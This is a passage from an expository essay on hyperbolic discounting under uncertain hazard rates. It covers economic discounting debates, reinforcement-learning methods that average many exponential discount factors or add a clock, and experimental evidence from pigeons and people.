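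Averaging over people's preferences can give even more weight to a minority. In *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, Dong, Tol and Wang (2025) used survey answers from 79,273 people in 76 countries to estimate how each person weighs the future. They then calculated the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage from emitting one more tonne, using each person's preferences. The median is $7 and the mean is about $31. The mean is 5.6 times the $5.40 calculated from average preferences, because a patient minority has very high values. Two other ways of converting the survey answers into discount rates give ratios of 4.1 and 14.4. The ratio reaches 195 if the model assumes that warming brings benefits at first and damage later, because the high average discount rate gives more weight to the early benefits, while the patient minority's low rates give more weight to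 the later damage.

### Interest rates that wander

Weitzman's 1998 model needs several possible long-run rates. The model of Farmer and Geanakoplos described earlier, from their *Hyperbolic Discounting is Rational* (2009), starts from a single known rate that then changes at random, so the average is over all the paths the rate might take:

D(t) = E[exp(−∫₀ᵗ r(x) dx)]

Paths on which the rate stays near zero eventually make up most of this average. Masoliver, Montero and colleagues (2013) report in *Uncertain growth and the value of the future* that the discount function eventually falls in proportion to t^(−1/2), so a payoff must be four times as far away to lose half its weight. A gamma prior with α = 0.5 gives the same long tail, and in both cases the weights add up to infinity. According to the Santa Fe Institute, the model can make an investment's value after 500 years a million times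 as large as exponential discounting would.

Historical interest rates don't clearly behave this way. Masoliver and colleagues examined up to three centuries of data from 14 countries and found that real rates, meaning rates after inflation, were negative about a quarter of the time. A rate that changes only in proportion to its own size can't become negative, so they use a model in which rates fluctuate but tend to return to a mean. In this model the discount function is again exponential in the long run, at a rate below the mean. For the nine countries with stable rates, the mean is 2.7% and the long-run rate is 2.1%, a much smaller reduction than in the wandering model.

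In the other five countries the estimated long-run rate is negative, so a dollar would count for more the later it arrives. Masoliver and colleagues don't recommend using those estimates, which partly reflect periods of hyperinflation. Unlike these rates, a hazard rate can't be negative, because the chance of still running at step 200 can't exceed the chance of still running at step 100.

### The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

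A more important difference is that the averages measure different things. For an agent with an unknown hazard, a reward either arrives or doesn't, and averaging survival probabilities gives the expected number of rewards the agent will collect. In Weitzman's problem, the payoff arrives in every scenario, but the return the money could have earned elsewhere varies. The planner therefore has to convert dollars at one date into dollars at another, and the answer seems to depend on the target date.

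In 2004 Christian Gollier pointed out that converting a project's cost to future money can reverse the result Weitzman got by converting its payoff to today's money. Suppose a project costs 5 cents now and pays $1 in 100 years, and the interest rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. By Weitzman's method, the payoff is worth 18.4 cents today on average, so the project is worthwhile. By Gollier's, the 5 cents invested at the market rate would grow to either 14 cents or $55, about $27 on average, so the project looks far worse than investing the money. As the horizon grows, the effective rate falls towards the lowest possible rate in Weitzman's calculation and rises towards the highest in Gollier's.

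Gollier and Weitzman (2009) resolve the conflict in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* by taking into account how much an extra dollar is worth to people in each scenario. If investments earn 7% for a century, people at the end of it are far richer than if they earn 1%, so an extra dollar benefits them less. If people's utility is the logarithm of their consumption and they save optimally, the 7% scenario has a weight of only 0.25%, instead of 50%, in the average over future money. The 5 cents grow to a weighted average of 27 cents, which is less than the $1 from the project, so both methods recommend the project. Weitzman's original formula is exactly right for logarithmic utility. The probabilities need some adjustment for other utility functions, but the effective rate still falls towards the lowest one.

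The result requires the differences between scenarios to be permanent. Gollier shows elsewhere that the discount rate is the same at every horizon if each period's return is independent of the last, as with a hazard that changes at random before every step. Traeger (2012), in *What's the Rate?*, isn't satisfied with the resolution, because adjusting probabilities differently for each date could justify almost any discount formula. He argues that both rates are valid answers to different questions. Uncertainty about economic growth lowers the discount rate, while uncertainty about a project's own return raises the return that a risk-free project would need to match it. On his account, both kinds of uncertainty make distant payoffs more attractive.

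The puzzle doesn't arise for an agent that only wants to know how many rewards it will collect. The agent has no market in which to move rewards between dates, and if it breaks down early, it has no later self to compensate. The case for averaging survival probabilities therefore doesn't depend on how the dispute about interest rates is resolved.

### Evidence about very low hazards

The expected lifetime still depends on the prior over hazard rates near zero, and an agent learns little about those rates from its own survival. After the agent survives 100 steps, Bayes' rule multiplies the credence in each hazard rate λ by e^(−100λ) and then rescales. This factor is 0.00005 for a rate of 0.1, 0.990 for a rate of 0.0001 and 0.9999 for a rate of 0.000001. Surviving 100 steps therefore nearly rules out the first rate but hardly distinguishes the other two.

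The distinction greatly affects the expected lifetime. If the robot moves a hundredth of its 1% credence from the rate of 0.0001 to 0.000001, its expected lifetime rises from 110 steps to 209. The robot is unlikely to learn anything in its first few thousand steps that would show whether this change was right.

Uncertain interest rates pose a similar problem. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) finds that, in two centuries of US data, a model in which rates return to a mean is indistinguishable from one in which they don't, even though the two can imply very different weights for the distant future. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* finds that the expected discounted harm from warming approaches infinity in its model if there is even an infinitesimal probability that the rate of pure time preference is near zero.

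Breakdowns are much more informative than survival. Suppose a second robot with the same hazard rate breaks down after 7 steps. The first robot should cut its credence in the rate of 0.0001 from 1% to about 0.002%, and its expected lifetime falls from 110 steps to 10.2. With an exponential prior of mean 0.1, the same breakdown raises α from 1 to 2, so the expected lifetime falls from infinity to 17 steps. An agent never observes its own breakdown, so it has to observe others' and be confident that they have the same hazard rate. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that it is a sturdier model, most of its expected lifetime comes from that possibility again.

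### Limits on lifetime and the size of distant rewards

If the agent knows that it can't last beyond a certain date, very low hazards lose most of their influence. Suppose the robot with two possible hazard rates can run for at most 1,000 steps before the hospital scraps it. Its expected lifetime falls from 110 steps to 19, and the low hazard accounts for about half of the 19. With a limit of 100 steps, the expected lifetime is 10.9 steps and the low hazard accounts for 9% of it. Under the exponential prior, a limit of 1,000 steps reduces the expected lifetime from infinity to 46 steps.

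Ageing also keeps the expected lifetime finite, without a fixed date. If every robot's hazard rises by 5% per step and the prior over frailty is exponential with mean 0.1, the expected lifetime is 13.9 steps. A small pure time preference keeps the total finite too. With a rate of 0.001 per step and the same prior, but without ageing, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth about 41.

Even without such limits, the long life affects a choice only if enough reward lies far away. The robot with two possible hazard rates has a 1% chance of reaching step 100, so a single reward at that step must be about 100 times as large as a reward now to be worth waiting for. An endless stream of rewards can be large enough. Suppose the robot can either earn 1 per step from the start or spend 100 steps building a better workshop and then earn 1.2 per step. If it were certain of a hazard of 0.1, the first option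 would be worth 10 and the second almost nothing. With 1% credence in the low hazard, the options are worth 110 and 119, so a risk-neutral robot should build the workshop, even though it has a 99% chance of breaking down before finishing. But if the hospital will scrap it after 1,000 steps, the options are worth 19 and 10, so it should start earning immediately.

When both rewards are distant, however, the low hazard determines which is better, even if the agent gives it very little credence. The robot should prefer 102 at step 400 to 100 at step 300, since its hazard is almost certainly the low one if it survives to collect either. But as seen from step 0, the first is worth 0.98 and the second 0.97, so choosing wrongly loses only a hundredth of a unit.

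Risk aversion can also reverse the choice about the workshop. If the robot maximises the expected square root of its total reward, that expectation is 3.7 for earning immediately and 0.96 for building the workshop. The low-hazard case accounts for only about a quarter of the 3.7, because a life 1,000 times as long counts only about 32 times as much under the square root.

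## Reinforcement learning over multiple horizons

If engineers know a robot's hazard prior and have an accurate map of the hospital, they can compute the value of every plan in advance. Most reinforcement learning agents have no such map and estimate values from their own experience. The usual method relies on exponential discounting and doesn't work with hyperbolic discounting. Researchers have solved this in two ways, by having the agent learn values for many exponential discount rates at once and by giving it a clock.

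### Why temporal-difference learning needs exponential discounting

Temporal-difference learning updates the estimated value of a state after each step, without waiting for the episode to end. The agent takes the reward from that step, adds γ times its estimate for the next state, and moves its old estimate part of the way towards this sum. Suppose the hospital robot values the pharmacy door at 0.60, takes a step that gives no reward, and reaches a corridor it values at 0.80. With γ = 0.9, the sum is 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72. With a learning rate of 0.1, the robot closes a tenth of the gap and now values the door at 0.612. Q-learning, the best-known version, does this for each pair of state and action. Its estimates, called Q-values, are the returns the agent expects if it takes the action now and the best actions afterwards.

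This works because exponential weights keep the same proportions. After the first step they are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which is γ times the original list 1, γ, γ². The future therefore contributes exactly γ times the next state's value. For the hyperbola with k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. After the first step they are 1/2 times the list 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on, which differs from the original list.

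The difference can lead to wrong values. Suppose state A gives a reward of 1 immediately and state B gives a reward of 2 after one more step. Under the hyperbola, both states are worth 1. One step earlier, reaching A is worth 1/2 and reaching B is worth 2/3. No formula that uses only the next state's hyperbolic value can produce both numbers, because that value is the same for A and B. With exponential discounting at γ = 0.5, both states are again worth 1, and reaching either one is worth 1/2 a step earlier.

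Fedus and colleagues mention that Nathaniel Daw and David Touretzky concluded in 2000 that hyperbolic discounting did not suit temporal-difference learning. Ten years later, William Alexander and Joshua Brown proposed a version of temporal-difference learning that imitates hyperbolic discounting by making the discount depend on the size of the value estimate, with two extra parameters. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, such methods can't find the best policy for a discount function chosen in advance, because they account for time only through the size of the value.

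### Averaging many exponential values

An agent can keep a separate exponential value for each of many discount factors and average them when it has to choose. Since a hyperbola is a mixture of exponential curves, the same mixture of exponential values gives the hyperbolic value:

Q^d(s,a) = ∫₀¹ w(γ) Q^γ(s,a) dγ

Here w(γ) is the weight on each discount factor, and Q^γ is the value that ordinary temporal-difference learning estimates for that factor. For k = 1, all factors have equal weight. One step before state A, the exponential value is γ, and one step before state B it is 2γ². Their averages over γ from 0 to 1 are 1/2 and 2/3, the correct hyperbolic values. Together, the exponential values keep information about timing that a single hyperbolic value loses.

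Zeb Kurth-Nelson and David Redish (2009) had this idea first, as a model of how animals choose. Fedus and colleagues describe their model as a set of small agents, called μAgents, that each learn with their own discount factor and together vote on the action. It came close to hyperbolic discounting in a simulated version of James Mazur's adjusting-delay experiment, in which the experimenter changes the delay of a larger reward until the animal is indifferent between it and a smaller one. (Recordings from dopamine neurons bear on whether brains work like this.)

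Voting and averaging can lead to different choices. Suppose an agent with k = 1 can have 1 now or 3 after three steps. The hyperbolic values are 1 and 3/4, so an averaging agent always takes the 1. A small agent with discount factor γ prefers the later reward if 3γ³ is more than 1, which is true for every γ above 0.69. A small agent picked at random would therefore wait 31% of the time. Fedus and colleagues use the weighted average.

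The averaging formula holds for a fixed policy, so all the exponential values have to describe the same future actions. If each discount factor could assume its own favourite action in the example above, the average would be 1.27, although no policy is worth more than 1. (An agent would get 1.27 on average if someone told it its chance of surviving each step before it chose.)

### A finite set of discount factors

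An unobserved hazard rate has the same effect on expected returns as a discount function, so the agent of Fedus and colleagues can train without hazard, using the matching discount function, and then act well when the hazard is present. The weight w(γ) is the prior density of γ, the chance of surviving one step. For an exponential hazard prior with k = 0.05, it is 20γ¹⁹, which puts 64% of the weight on discount factors above 0.95 and 18% on those above 0.99. A uniform prior over hazard rates from 0 to m gives w(γ) = 1/(mγ) for discount factors between e^(−m) and 1, and no weight to smaller ones.

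Since an agent can't learn infinitely many values, Fedus and colleagues choose a finite list of factors γ₁, γ₂ and so on, and replace the integral by a sum of rectangles:

Q^d(s,a) ≈ Σ (γ_{i+1} − γ_i) · w(γ_i) · Q^{γ_i}(s,a)

The choice of discount factors matters most at long delays. With k = 1 and only four equally weighted factors, 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, the prospects of reaching A and B are 0.5 and 0.656, close to the correct 0.5 and 0.667. But a reward 50 steps away gets a weight of 0.0003 instead of 0.0196, because even 0.875^50 is only about 0.001. Fedus and colleagues therefore concentrate their factors near 1.

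Fedus and colleagues also set a largest factor, since learning can become unstable as γ approaches 1. This limits how long the agent can imitate a hyperbola. A weighted average of exponential curves never rises above the slowest-falling one, so if the largest factor is 0.99, the average is at most 0.99^t. In a test task with k = 0.05, they report a mean squared error of 0.002 when the largest factor was 0.999, 0.233 when it was 0.99, and 1.638 when it was 0.95.

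### Pathworld

In that test task, called Pathworld, the agent makes one decision. It chooses one of several paths and follows it until it reaches the end or dies. Path i is i² steps long and has a reward of i at the end, so longer paths have larger rewards but are riskier. The environment draws the hazard rate for each episode from an exponential prior with mean 0.05. The chance of surviving i² steps is then 1/(1 + 0.05i²), and path i is worth i/(1 + 0.05i²). The table compares this true value with the estimates of two agents that each use a single discount factor.

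| Path | Steps | True value | Value at γ = 0.975 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.67 | 1.81 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.22 | 2.67 | 3.41 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.22 | 2.66 | 3.89 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.03 | 2.02 | 4.28 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.67 | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| 15 | 225 | 1.22 | 0.05 | 1.56 |

Paths 4 and 5 are equally good and better than all others. Fedus and colleagues tuned γ to 0.975 so that the exponential agent also chooses correctly, but its estimates are too high for the middle paths and far too low for the long ones. They measured a mean squared error over all paths of 0.002 for the hyperbolic agent with the correct k, and between 0.566 and 2.809 for agents with a single discount factor. The formulas also give 0.566 for γ = 0.975 with 15 paths.

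These errors make a wrong discount factor look more harmful than it is in this task. The agent with γ = 0.99 overestimates path 7 by a factor of two and chooses it, but path 7 is worth only 9% less than the best path. The errors would matter more if only paths 1 and 10 were available, because the agent with γ = 0.975 would then choose path 1, which is worth 43% less than path 10. A discount factor tuned to one set of paths can therefore lead to bad choices from another, whereas the correct hyperbola ranks the paths in any set correctly.

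An agent is unlikely to know k exactly, so Fedus and colleagues also tested agents with the wrong k. The error was 0.493 for k = 0.1, 0.814 for k = 0.025 and 1.281 for k = 0.2. They conclude that a hyperbola with the wrong k is generally more reliable than a single discount factor. The best single factor had a lower error than two of these three agents, but unlike them it had been tuned to the task.

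In the last test, the true hazard came from a uniform prior with the same mean, while the agent still assumed an exponential one. Its error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for γ = 0.975, 0.470 for γ = 0.95 and 4.029 for γ = 0.99. Fedus and colleagues take this as evidence that hyperbolic discounting is robust to a wrong prior. But the agent's advantage over γ = 0.975 is small and may come from its approximation of the hyperbola. With 15 paths, an exact hyperbola would have an error of 0.268, no better than γ = 0.975. It overvalues path 10, for example, at 1.67 instead of the 1.00 it is worth under the uniform prior. The agent approximates the hyperbola with a finite sum, which undervalues long paths and so brings its estimates closer to the true values here.

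### Atari games in 2019

Fedus and colleagues then tried the method on Atari 2600 games, a standard test at the time for learning from screen images. They started from Rainbow, a strong 2018 agent that combined several improvements to Q-learning. Their version processed the screen with one neural network and added a small output layer for each of ten discount factors, so estimating the extra values took little computation.

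The hyperbolic agent scored higher than Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games, with three training runs per game. Unlike Rainbow, it learned values for ten horizons and used their hyperbolic average to choose actions. To separate the two effects, Fedus and colleagues trained another agent that learned all ten values but chose actions by the exponential value with the largest discount factor. It did nearly as well, and they found no significant difference between the two agents. They attribute the gain to the additional learning targets, known as an auxiliary task, which seem to help the network form a better representation of the screen.

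The settings Fedus and colleagues list may be another reason the two agents did equally well. The hyperbolic agent used k = 0.01 and a largest factor of 0.99. A hyperbola with that k gives a reward 300 steps away a weight of 0.25, but the agent's sum can give it at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or 0.049, the weight the exponential agent gives it. At long delays, the "hyperbolic" agent was therefore slightly less patient than the exponential one, so the experiment provides little evidence of how an agent with a true hyperbola would have played.

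Atari also lacks the conditions under which hyperbolic discounting should help. According to Fedus and colleagues, the agent must face an unknown hazard and must choose between smaller, nearer rewards and larger, later ones. If the hazard is known, one discount factor is correct. If the best path in the short run is also the best in the long run, every discount function leads to it. The main outside risk in the Atari games was that the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

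The auxiliary task helped on most games in the full set. In the published scores, the agent with ten values beat Rainbow on 39 of 60 games, lost on 18 and tied on 3. Its score rose from about 11,800 to 65,000 in *Seaquest* but fell from about 21,600 to 900 in *Private Eye*. Each game had three runs, so some of these differences are probably noise.

The extra values also worked badly with one part of Rainbow, a memory that more often replays experiences with larger prediction errors. In a separate test on 10 games, this memory lowered the score of the ten-horizon agent on 4 of them. Fedus and colleagues had ranked experiences by their average error across the ten horizons, and preliminary runs suggested that ranking them by the error for the largest discount factor works better.

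### Why the policy needs a clock

The agent of Fedus and colleagues applies the same hyperbolic discount function at every step, however long it has already survived. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* objects that the agent's value function and policy do not change with elapsed time, although the best policy does. Moghimi and colleagues add that such an agent has a goal that resets at every step, so its actions are not guaranteed to be best for any single fixed goal.

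This problem can't show up in Pathworld, because the agent makes its only decision at step 0. At that point it has survived no steps, so the original hyperbola is correct, and an agent with a clock would choose the same path.

Suppose the agent must walk down a corridor of 180 steps before it chooses a path. Only one agent in ten reaches the end, and one that does has good evidence that its hazard is low. Its k has fallen from 0.05 to 0.05/(1 + 0.05 × 180) = 0.005. With 15 paths, the best choice is now path 14, which is worth 7.07. An agent that still uses k = 0.05 chooses path 4 or path 5, worth 3.70 and 4.44. It loses at least 37% of the available value, even though it started with the correct prior.

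Both papers say that a static policy can't model "preference reversals", meaning changes in the best action as the agent survives and its estimated hazard falls, such as the change at the end of the corridor. An agent with a clock plans for that change from the start, so only the static agent reverses its preference in the usual sense.

### Values that depend on time

Both papers let the value depend on elapsed time as well as on the state. In discrete steps, the rule that Moghimi and colleagues give is

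Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + (d(t+1)/d(t)) · E[max Q_{t+1}(s′,a′)]

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. This has the same form as ordinary Q-learning, except that the one-step factor changes with t. For k = 1 the factor is 1/2 at step 0, 2/3 at step 1 and 3/4 at step 2. It also fixes the example of states A and B. At step 1 the agent values A at 1 and B at 2 × 2/3 = 4/3, and multiplying both by 1/2 gives 1/2 and 2/3 for step 0, which are the correct values. Temporal-difference learning therefore needs exponential discounting only if the agent ignores the time.

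*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* covers the same problem in continuous time, for an agent that already has a model of its environment. If the hazard rate is λ(t) and the value is V(x,t) in state x at time t, then under the best action

λ(t) · V(x,t) = reward rate + ∂V/∂t + expected rate of change of V as the state moves

The left side is the value the agent loses on average per unit of time because the process may end, and the right side is what it gains by continuing. To check the equation, suppose an agent earns 1 per unit of time in an environment that never changes, with a gamma prior of α = 2 and β = 20. After surviving for time t, its expected remaining lifetime is 20 + t, so its value is too. Its hazard is 2/(20 + t), so the left side is 2. The right side is also 2, because the reward rate is 1 and the value grows at a rate of 1. If the hazard were constant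 and known, ∂V/∂t would be zero and the agent wouldn't need to track elapsed time.

The method represents V with a neural network and trains it to satisfy the equation. It picks random states and times and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the equation's two sides. The paper applies this to two simulated problems. In one, a person can either spend their income for an immediate reward or invest it to earn more interest later. At first the person should spend, because the risk of termination may be high, but someone who survives long enough should start to invest. In the other problem, a point moves along a line with a small reward nearby on one side and a large one far away on the other. From some starting positions, it should go to the small reward, stay there for a while, and leave for the large one once the estimated hazard is low enough.

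The method can also infer a discount function from behaviour. When someone switches from one action to another, the two actions must be equally good for them at that moment. The paper searches for the α and β that make the values of the two actions as close as possible at the observed switching times. On simulated data, the search mostly points towards the true parameters. Real people's switching times could be used in the same way, but only if they plan optimally and the researcher knows the rewards they care about. The method also requires a finite set of actions and, according to the paper, will probably converge slowly when there are many possible states.

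Moghimi and colleagues adapt the averaging method instead. They keep a set of exponential values but let the weights depend on the time:

weight of γ_i at step t = w_i γ_i^t / Σ_j w_j γ_j^t

This is Bayes' rule. If each γ_i is a possible chance of surviving a step and w_i is its initial probability, the formula gives its probability after t steps of survival. With two equally likely factors of 0.9 and 0.999, the weight of 0.999 rises from 50% at step 0 to 99.5% at step 50. The network receives the step number as an input. During learning, all the exponential values use the same next action, the one with the highest weighted average value. This avoids the overestimate that arises if each discount factor uses the action with the highest value under that factor alone.

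### Atari games in 2026

Moghimi and colleagues compared their agent with a version that uses the same hyperbolic discount function but keeps the weights fixed. The agent with changing weights scored higher on 39 of 50 Atari games, with three runs per game. Its average improvement was 40% and the median was 18%. They trained on 40 million frames instead of the usual 200 million and left out five particularly hard games, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. They aimed to test whether the clock matters and do not claim the best Atari scores.

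An agent that is given the time could do better only because the time helps it predict what happens in the game. To rule this out, Moghimi and colleagues also gave the time to a version that kept the inconsistent objective, and their agent still did considerably better. They conclude that the improvement comes from the consistent objective.

Greater patience may explain part of the gain. As an episode goes on, the weight shifts to the largest discount factor. If factors of 0.97 and 0.99 start with equal weight, 0.97 has only 0.2% of the weight after 300 steps, about 20 seconds of play. So for most of a long game, the agent with changing weights acts almost like an exponential agent with the longest horizon, while the agent with fixed weights stays as impatient as it was at the start. Atari scores don't discount later points, so the more patient agent has an advantage whether or not its plans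 are consistent.

### Six plans from three attitudes to risk

Their agent also handles aversion to risk in the total reward. Whether a risk-averse agent should take a gamble can depend on whether it has already collected a reward of 5 or 500, so Moghimi and colleagues add a running total of past rewards, called the stock, to the state. They rescale the stock at each step to make it comparable with future rewards.

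Moghimi and colleagues show how risk and discounting interact in a grid world with six targets, the nearest two of which appeared in the background section. The discount functions again use γ = 0.8 and k = 1. For risk-averse agents, they use the entropic risk measure −(1/β) ln E[e^(−βG)], where G is the total discounted reward and a larger β means more risk aversion. They set β to 0.5 for mild risk aversion and 1.5 for strong. Each of the six combinations of discount function and attitude to risk leads the agent to a different target.

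| Target | Delay in steps | Reward | Agent that chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 or 0 | Risk-neutral, hyperbolic |
| 2 | 3 | 70 or 0 | Risk-neutral, exponential |
| 3 | 5 | 40 or 10 | Mildly risk-averse, exponential |
| 4 | 7 | 20 for certain | Strongly risk-averse, exponential |
| 5 | 9 | 70 or 20 | Mildly risk-averse, hyperbolic |
| 6 | 11 | 40 or 30 | Strongly risk-averse, hyperbolic |

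When a target has two possible rewards, they are equally likely. A risk-averse agent avoids the first two targets, since either may give no reward. With exponential discounting, mild risk aversion lowers the value of target 1 from 16 to 1.4. Whether the agent then waits for a distant target depends on the discount function. The hyperbola discounts more steeply than γ = 0.8 for the first three steps and less steeply after the fourth. Between targets 4 and 6, a reward loses 59% of its weight under exponential discounting but only 33% under the hyperbola, so the strongly risk-averse hyperbolic agent goes on to target 6. As in Pathworld, the agent makes a single commitment at the start, so the example can't show whether an agent would keep to its plan.

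Moghimi and colleagues also test a simulated investor who starts with a wealth of 100 and chooses among 15 portfolios. The investor can pay 100 for one goal halfway through, or save for a goal at the end that costs 150 and is worth twice as much. Over 30 periods, a risk-neutral hyperbolic agent with k = 0.05 bought the early goal in 44% of simulations and the late one in 59%, while an exponential agent with γ = 0.99 bought them in 28% and 70%. They take this as evidence that exponential discounting fails to capture such preferences.

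However, the investor receives rewards on only two dates, so for a risk-neutral agent only the relative weight of those dates matters. For the hyperbola, period 30 has 0.4/0.571 = 70% of the weight of period 15. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9765 has the same ratio and would make the same choices, so the 44% depends on how much the agent discounts between the two dates, not on the shape of its curve. The shape matters only when the same agent faces problems of different lengths. In the 10-period version, the γ that matches the hyperbola is 0.964, so no single exponential agent would match it in both versions.

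### Capping the one-step factor

Hyperbolic discounting also causes problems when an episode has no fixed end. Its one-step factor approaches 1, so the repeated updates that shrink errors under exponential discounting gradually stop shrinking them. The total value can be infinite, like the expected lifetime under an exponential prior. Fedus and colleagues avoid these problems by considering only episodes that end. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* assumes a gamma prior with α above 1, which excludes the exact hyperbola.

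Moghimi and colleagues suggest capping the one-step discount factor. With k = 0.1 and a cap of 0.99, the agent discounts hyperbolically until step 89, when the factor reaches 0.99, and exponentially from then on. This is equivalent to assuming that the hazard never falls below about 0.01 per step. A risk-neutral agent needs to track time only until step 89, because a stationary policy is enough once the factor is constant. Their averaging method also caps the one-step factor, which approaches the largest of the discount factors being averaged.

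### Learning when episode lengths are uncertain

Mandal and colleagues ask how quickly an agent can learn a good policy when episodes, such as users' visits to a website, have random lengths. The agent knows the distribution of lengths but not how long the current episode will last. It aims to maximise its total undiscounted reward over many episodes. They measure its regret, which is how much less reward it gets on average than if it had used the best policy from the start.

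An episode of random length H is equivalent to an endless process with discount function γ(h) = P(H ≥ h), the chance that the episode has at least h steps. Mandal and colleagues prove that an algorithm's regret in episodes of random length is no greater than its regret in the endless process, so they can design and analyse the algorithm for the endless process and then use it in the episodes.

The algorithm extends a method that Mohammad Azar and colleagues published in 2017 for episodes of fixed length. That method starts with estimates that are too high, so the agent tries actions it knows little about, and after each episode it recomputes the values from the last step backwards. When they recompute the values, Mandal and colleagues multiply the next step's value by the changing one-step factor, γ(h+1)/γ(h). Because there is no last step to start from, they cut the calculation off at the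 first step where the remaining weights add up to less than a chosen Δ. The agent keeps a separate table of Q-values for each step up to that point.

Planning for the average length instead would work poorly if a few episodes are very long. If γ(h) = 1/h², for example, the average episode lasts only 1.6 steps, but one in a hundred lasts at least ten. Planning for the longest episode one expects to see would cover those, but the horizon would be far too long for most episodes.

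Their results require the weights γ(1) + γ(2) + … to have a finite sum, which excludes 1/(1+h) but allows 1/h^p for every p above 1. The cut-off step grows with the number of episodes, and it grows faster when the weights shrink more slowly. If the agent trains for 1,000,000 episodes instead of 1,000, the cut-off step doubles with exponential discounting, but grows by a factor of about 10 with weights of 1/h² and about 300 with weights of 1/h^1.1. As p approaches 1, the factor approaches 1,000, so the number of tables the agent needs grows nearly in proportion to the number of episodes. If every episode must end within 1,000 steps, though, even weights of 1/h add up to only about 7.5, and the condition holds.

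Mandal and colleagues also give similar regret bounds for an agent that doesn't know the distribution of episode lengths and estimates it from past episodes. A program in training can do this because, unlike the hospital robot, it completes thousands of episodes.

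## Whether hazard explains the impatience of people and animals

Psychologists were fitting hyperbolas to choices before Sozou derived the curve from an unknown hazard rate. His derivation is a possible explanation of the curve, but it is correct only if people and animals doubt that delayed rewards will arrive, and doubt it enough to account for their impatience.

### Evidence that choices follow a hyperbola

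In the adjusting-delay experiments that Mazur published in 1987, a pigeon repeatedly chooses between two keys. One gives two seconds of access to grain after a fixed delay, and the other gives six seconds after an adjustable delay. The adjustable delay grows by a second if the pigeon keeps choosing the larger reward and shrinks by a second if it keeps choosing the smaller one. The delay eventually settles at a length where the pigeon chooses both keys about equally often. The experimenter then changes the fixed delay and starts again.

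Suppose that the value of grain is proportional to the time the bird can eat. An exponential discounter will then accept the same number of extra seconds for the larger reward, however long the fixed delay d is. For a hyperbolic discounter, 2/(1+kd) = 6/(1+kD) gives a delay for the larger reward of

D = 3d + 2/k

Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 per second, if a small reward after 1 second is worth as much as a large one after 5 seconds, then the small reward after 10 seconds is worth as much as the large one after 32. An exponential discounter who also valued the first two options equally would wait at most 14 seconds for the large reward when the small one took 10. For every second Mazur added to the delay before the small reward, his pigeons accepted more than one extra second of delay before the large one, as hyperbolic discounting predicts.

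For people, the best-known numbers come from Richard Thaler's 1981 questionnaire, which Frederick and colleagues summarise in their review. Thaler asked how much money people would want later instead of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after one month, $50 after one year and $100 after ten years. An exponential discounter who wants $20 after a month would want $474 after a year and about 15 quadrillion dollars after ten. A hyperbolic discounter would want $75 after a year and $615 after ten, which is much closer to the median answers but still too high. The more general curve that a gamma hazard prior produces, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1 years, gives $20, $50 and $151 for the three waits.

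The money in these questions was imaginary, which weakens the evidence. But the falling rate probably doesn't come from pooling people with different discount rates. If everyone discounted exponentially at their own rate, the median answer at every delay would come from the person with the median rate, so the medians would follow an exponential curve too.

### Whether people's beliefs about risk match their discounting

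According to the implicit-risk hypothesis, people treat a delayed reward as uncertain even when the experimenter says it is guaranteed. If so, a person's discount curve should match their beliefs about how likely they are to receive a reward after a delay. Luhmann and Bixter (2014), in *Subjective Hazard Rates Rationalize "Irrational" Temporal Preferences*, review two earlier studies that support this. Patak and Reynolds found that people who felt less certain of delayed rewards discounted them more. Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa found that people's stated probability of getting a reward fell hyperbolically with delay. However, participants in the second study always gave the probabilities after making their choices and were told to consider those choices, so the task may have made the probabilities match the choices.

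Luhmann and Bixter therefore asked 42 students about risks that had nothing to do with the experiment. One question was how likely an open seat in a college course was to still be open in a week, and another was how likely this was if the seat had already been open for 12 weeks. Other questions concerned job openings, coupons and a film's run in the cinema. On average, the students put the chance of survival at 44% for something with no known history, and at 48%, 50% and 53% for things that had already lasted a short, medium or long time. They thus judged things more likely to survive the longer they had already lasted, as an agent who doesn't know the hazard rate would.

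The students seem to have learned much less from an opening's survival than Sozou's agent does. If that agent gives a new opening a 44% chance of lasting a week, it should give one that has lasted 12 weeks a 93% chance of lasting another week. The students answered by moving a cursor along an unmarked scale between "very unlikely" and "very likely", which may have kept their answers near the middle.

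The same students also stated which smaller, sooner amounts of money they would value as much as larger, later ones. Students whose judged survival curves were further from exponential also tended to have less exponential discount curves (rank correlation 0.37), but those who expected more hazard did not discount more steeply. The hypothesis predicts both relationships, so this is only partial support. The second relationship may be missing because students' opinions about course seats are a poor guide to whether they expect an experimenter to pay. Estimated hazard levels correlated only weakly between scenarios.

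### Making the immediate reward risky as well

Another way to test the hypothesis is to add a known risk to both rewards. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma (1995) asked one group to choose between 100 guilders now and 110 in four weeks, and another to choose between 100 in 26 weeks and 110 in 30. Four more groups faced the same choices, but with a 90% or 50% chance of being paid. The table gives the share of each group that chose the earlier 100 guilders.

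| Choice | Certain payment | 90% chance of payment | 50% chance of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 now or 110 in 4 weeks | 82% | 54% | 39% |
| 100 in 26 weeks or 110 in 30 weeks | 37% | 25% | 33% |

When payment was certain, many more people took the earlier reward if it was immediate than if it was delayed. When the chance of payment was 50%, this difference almost disappeared. Bethany Weber and Gretchen Chapman later replicated the result.

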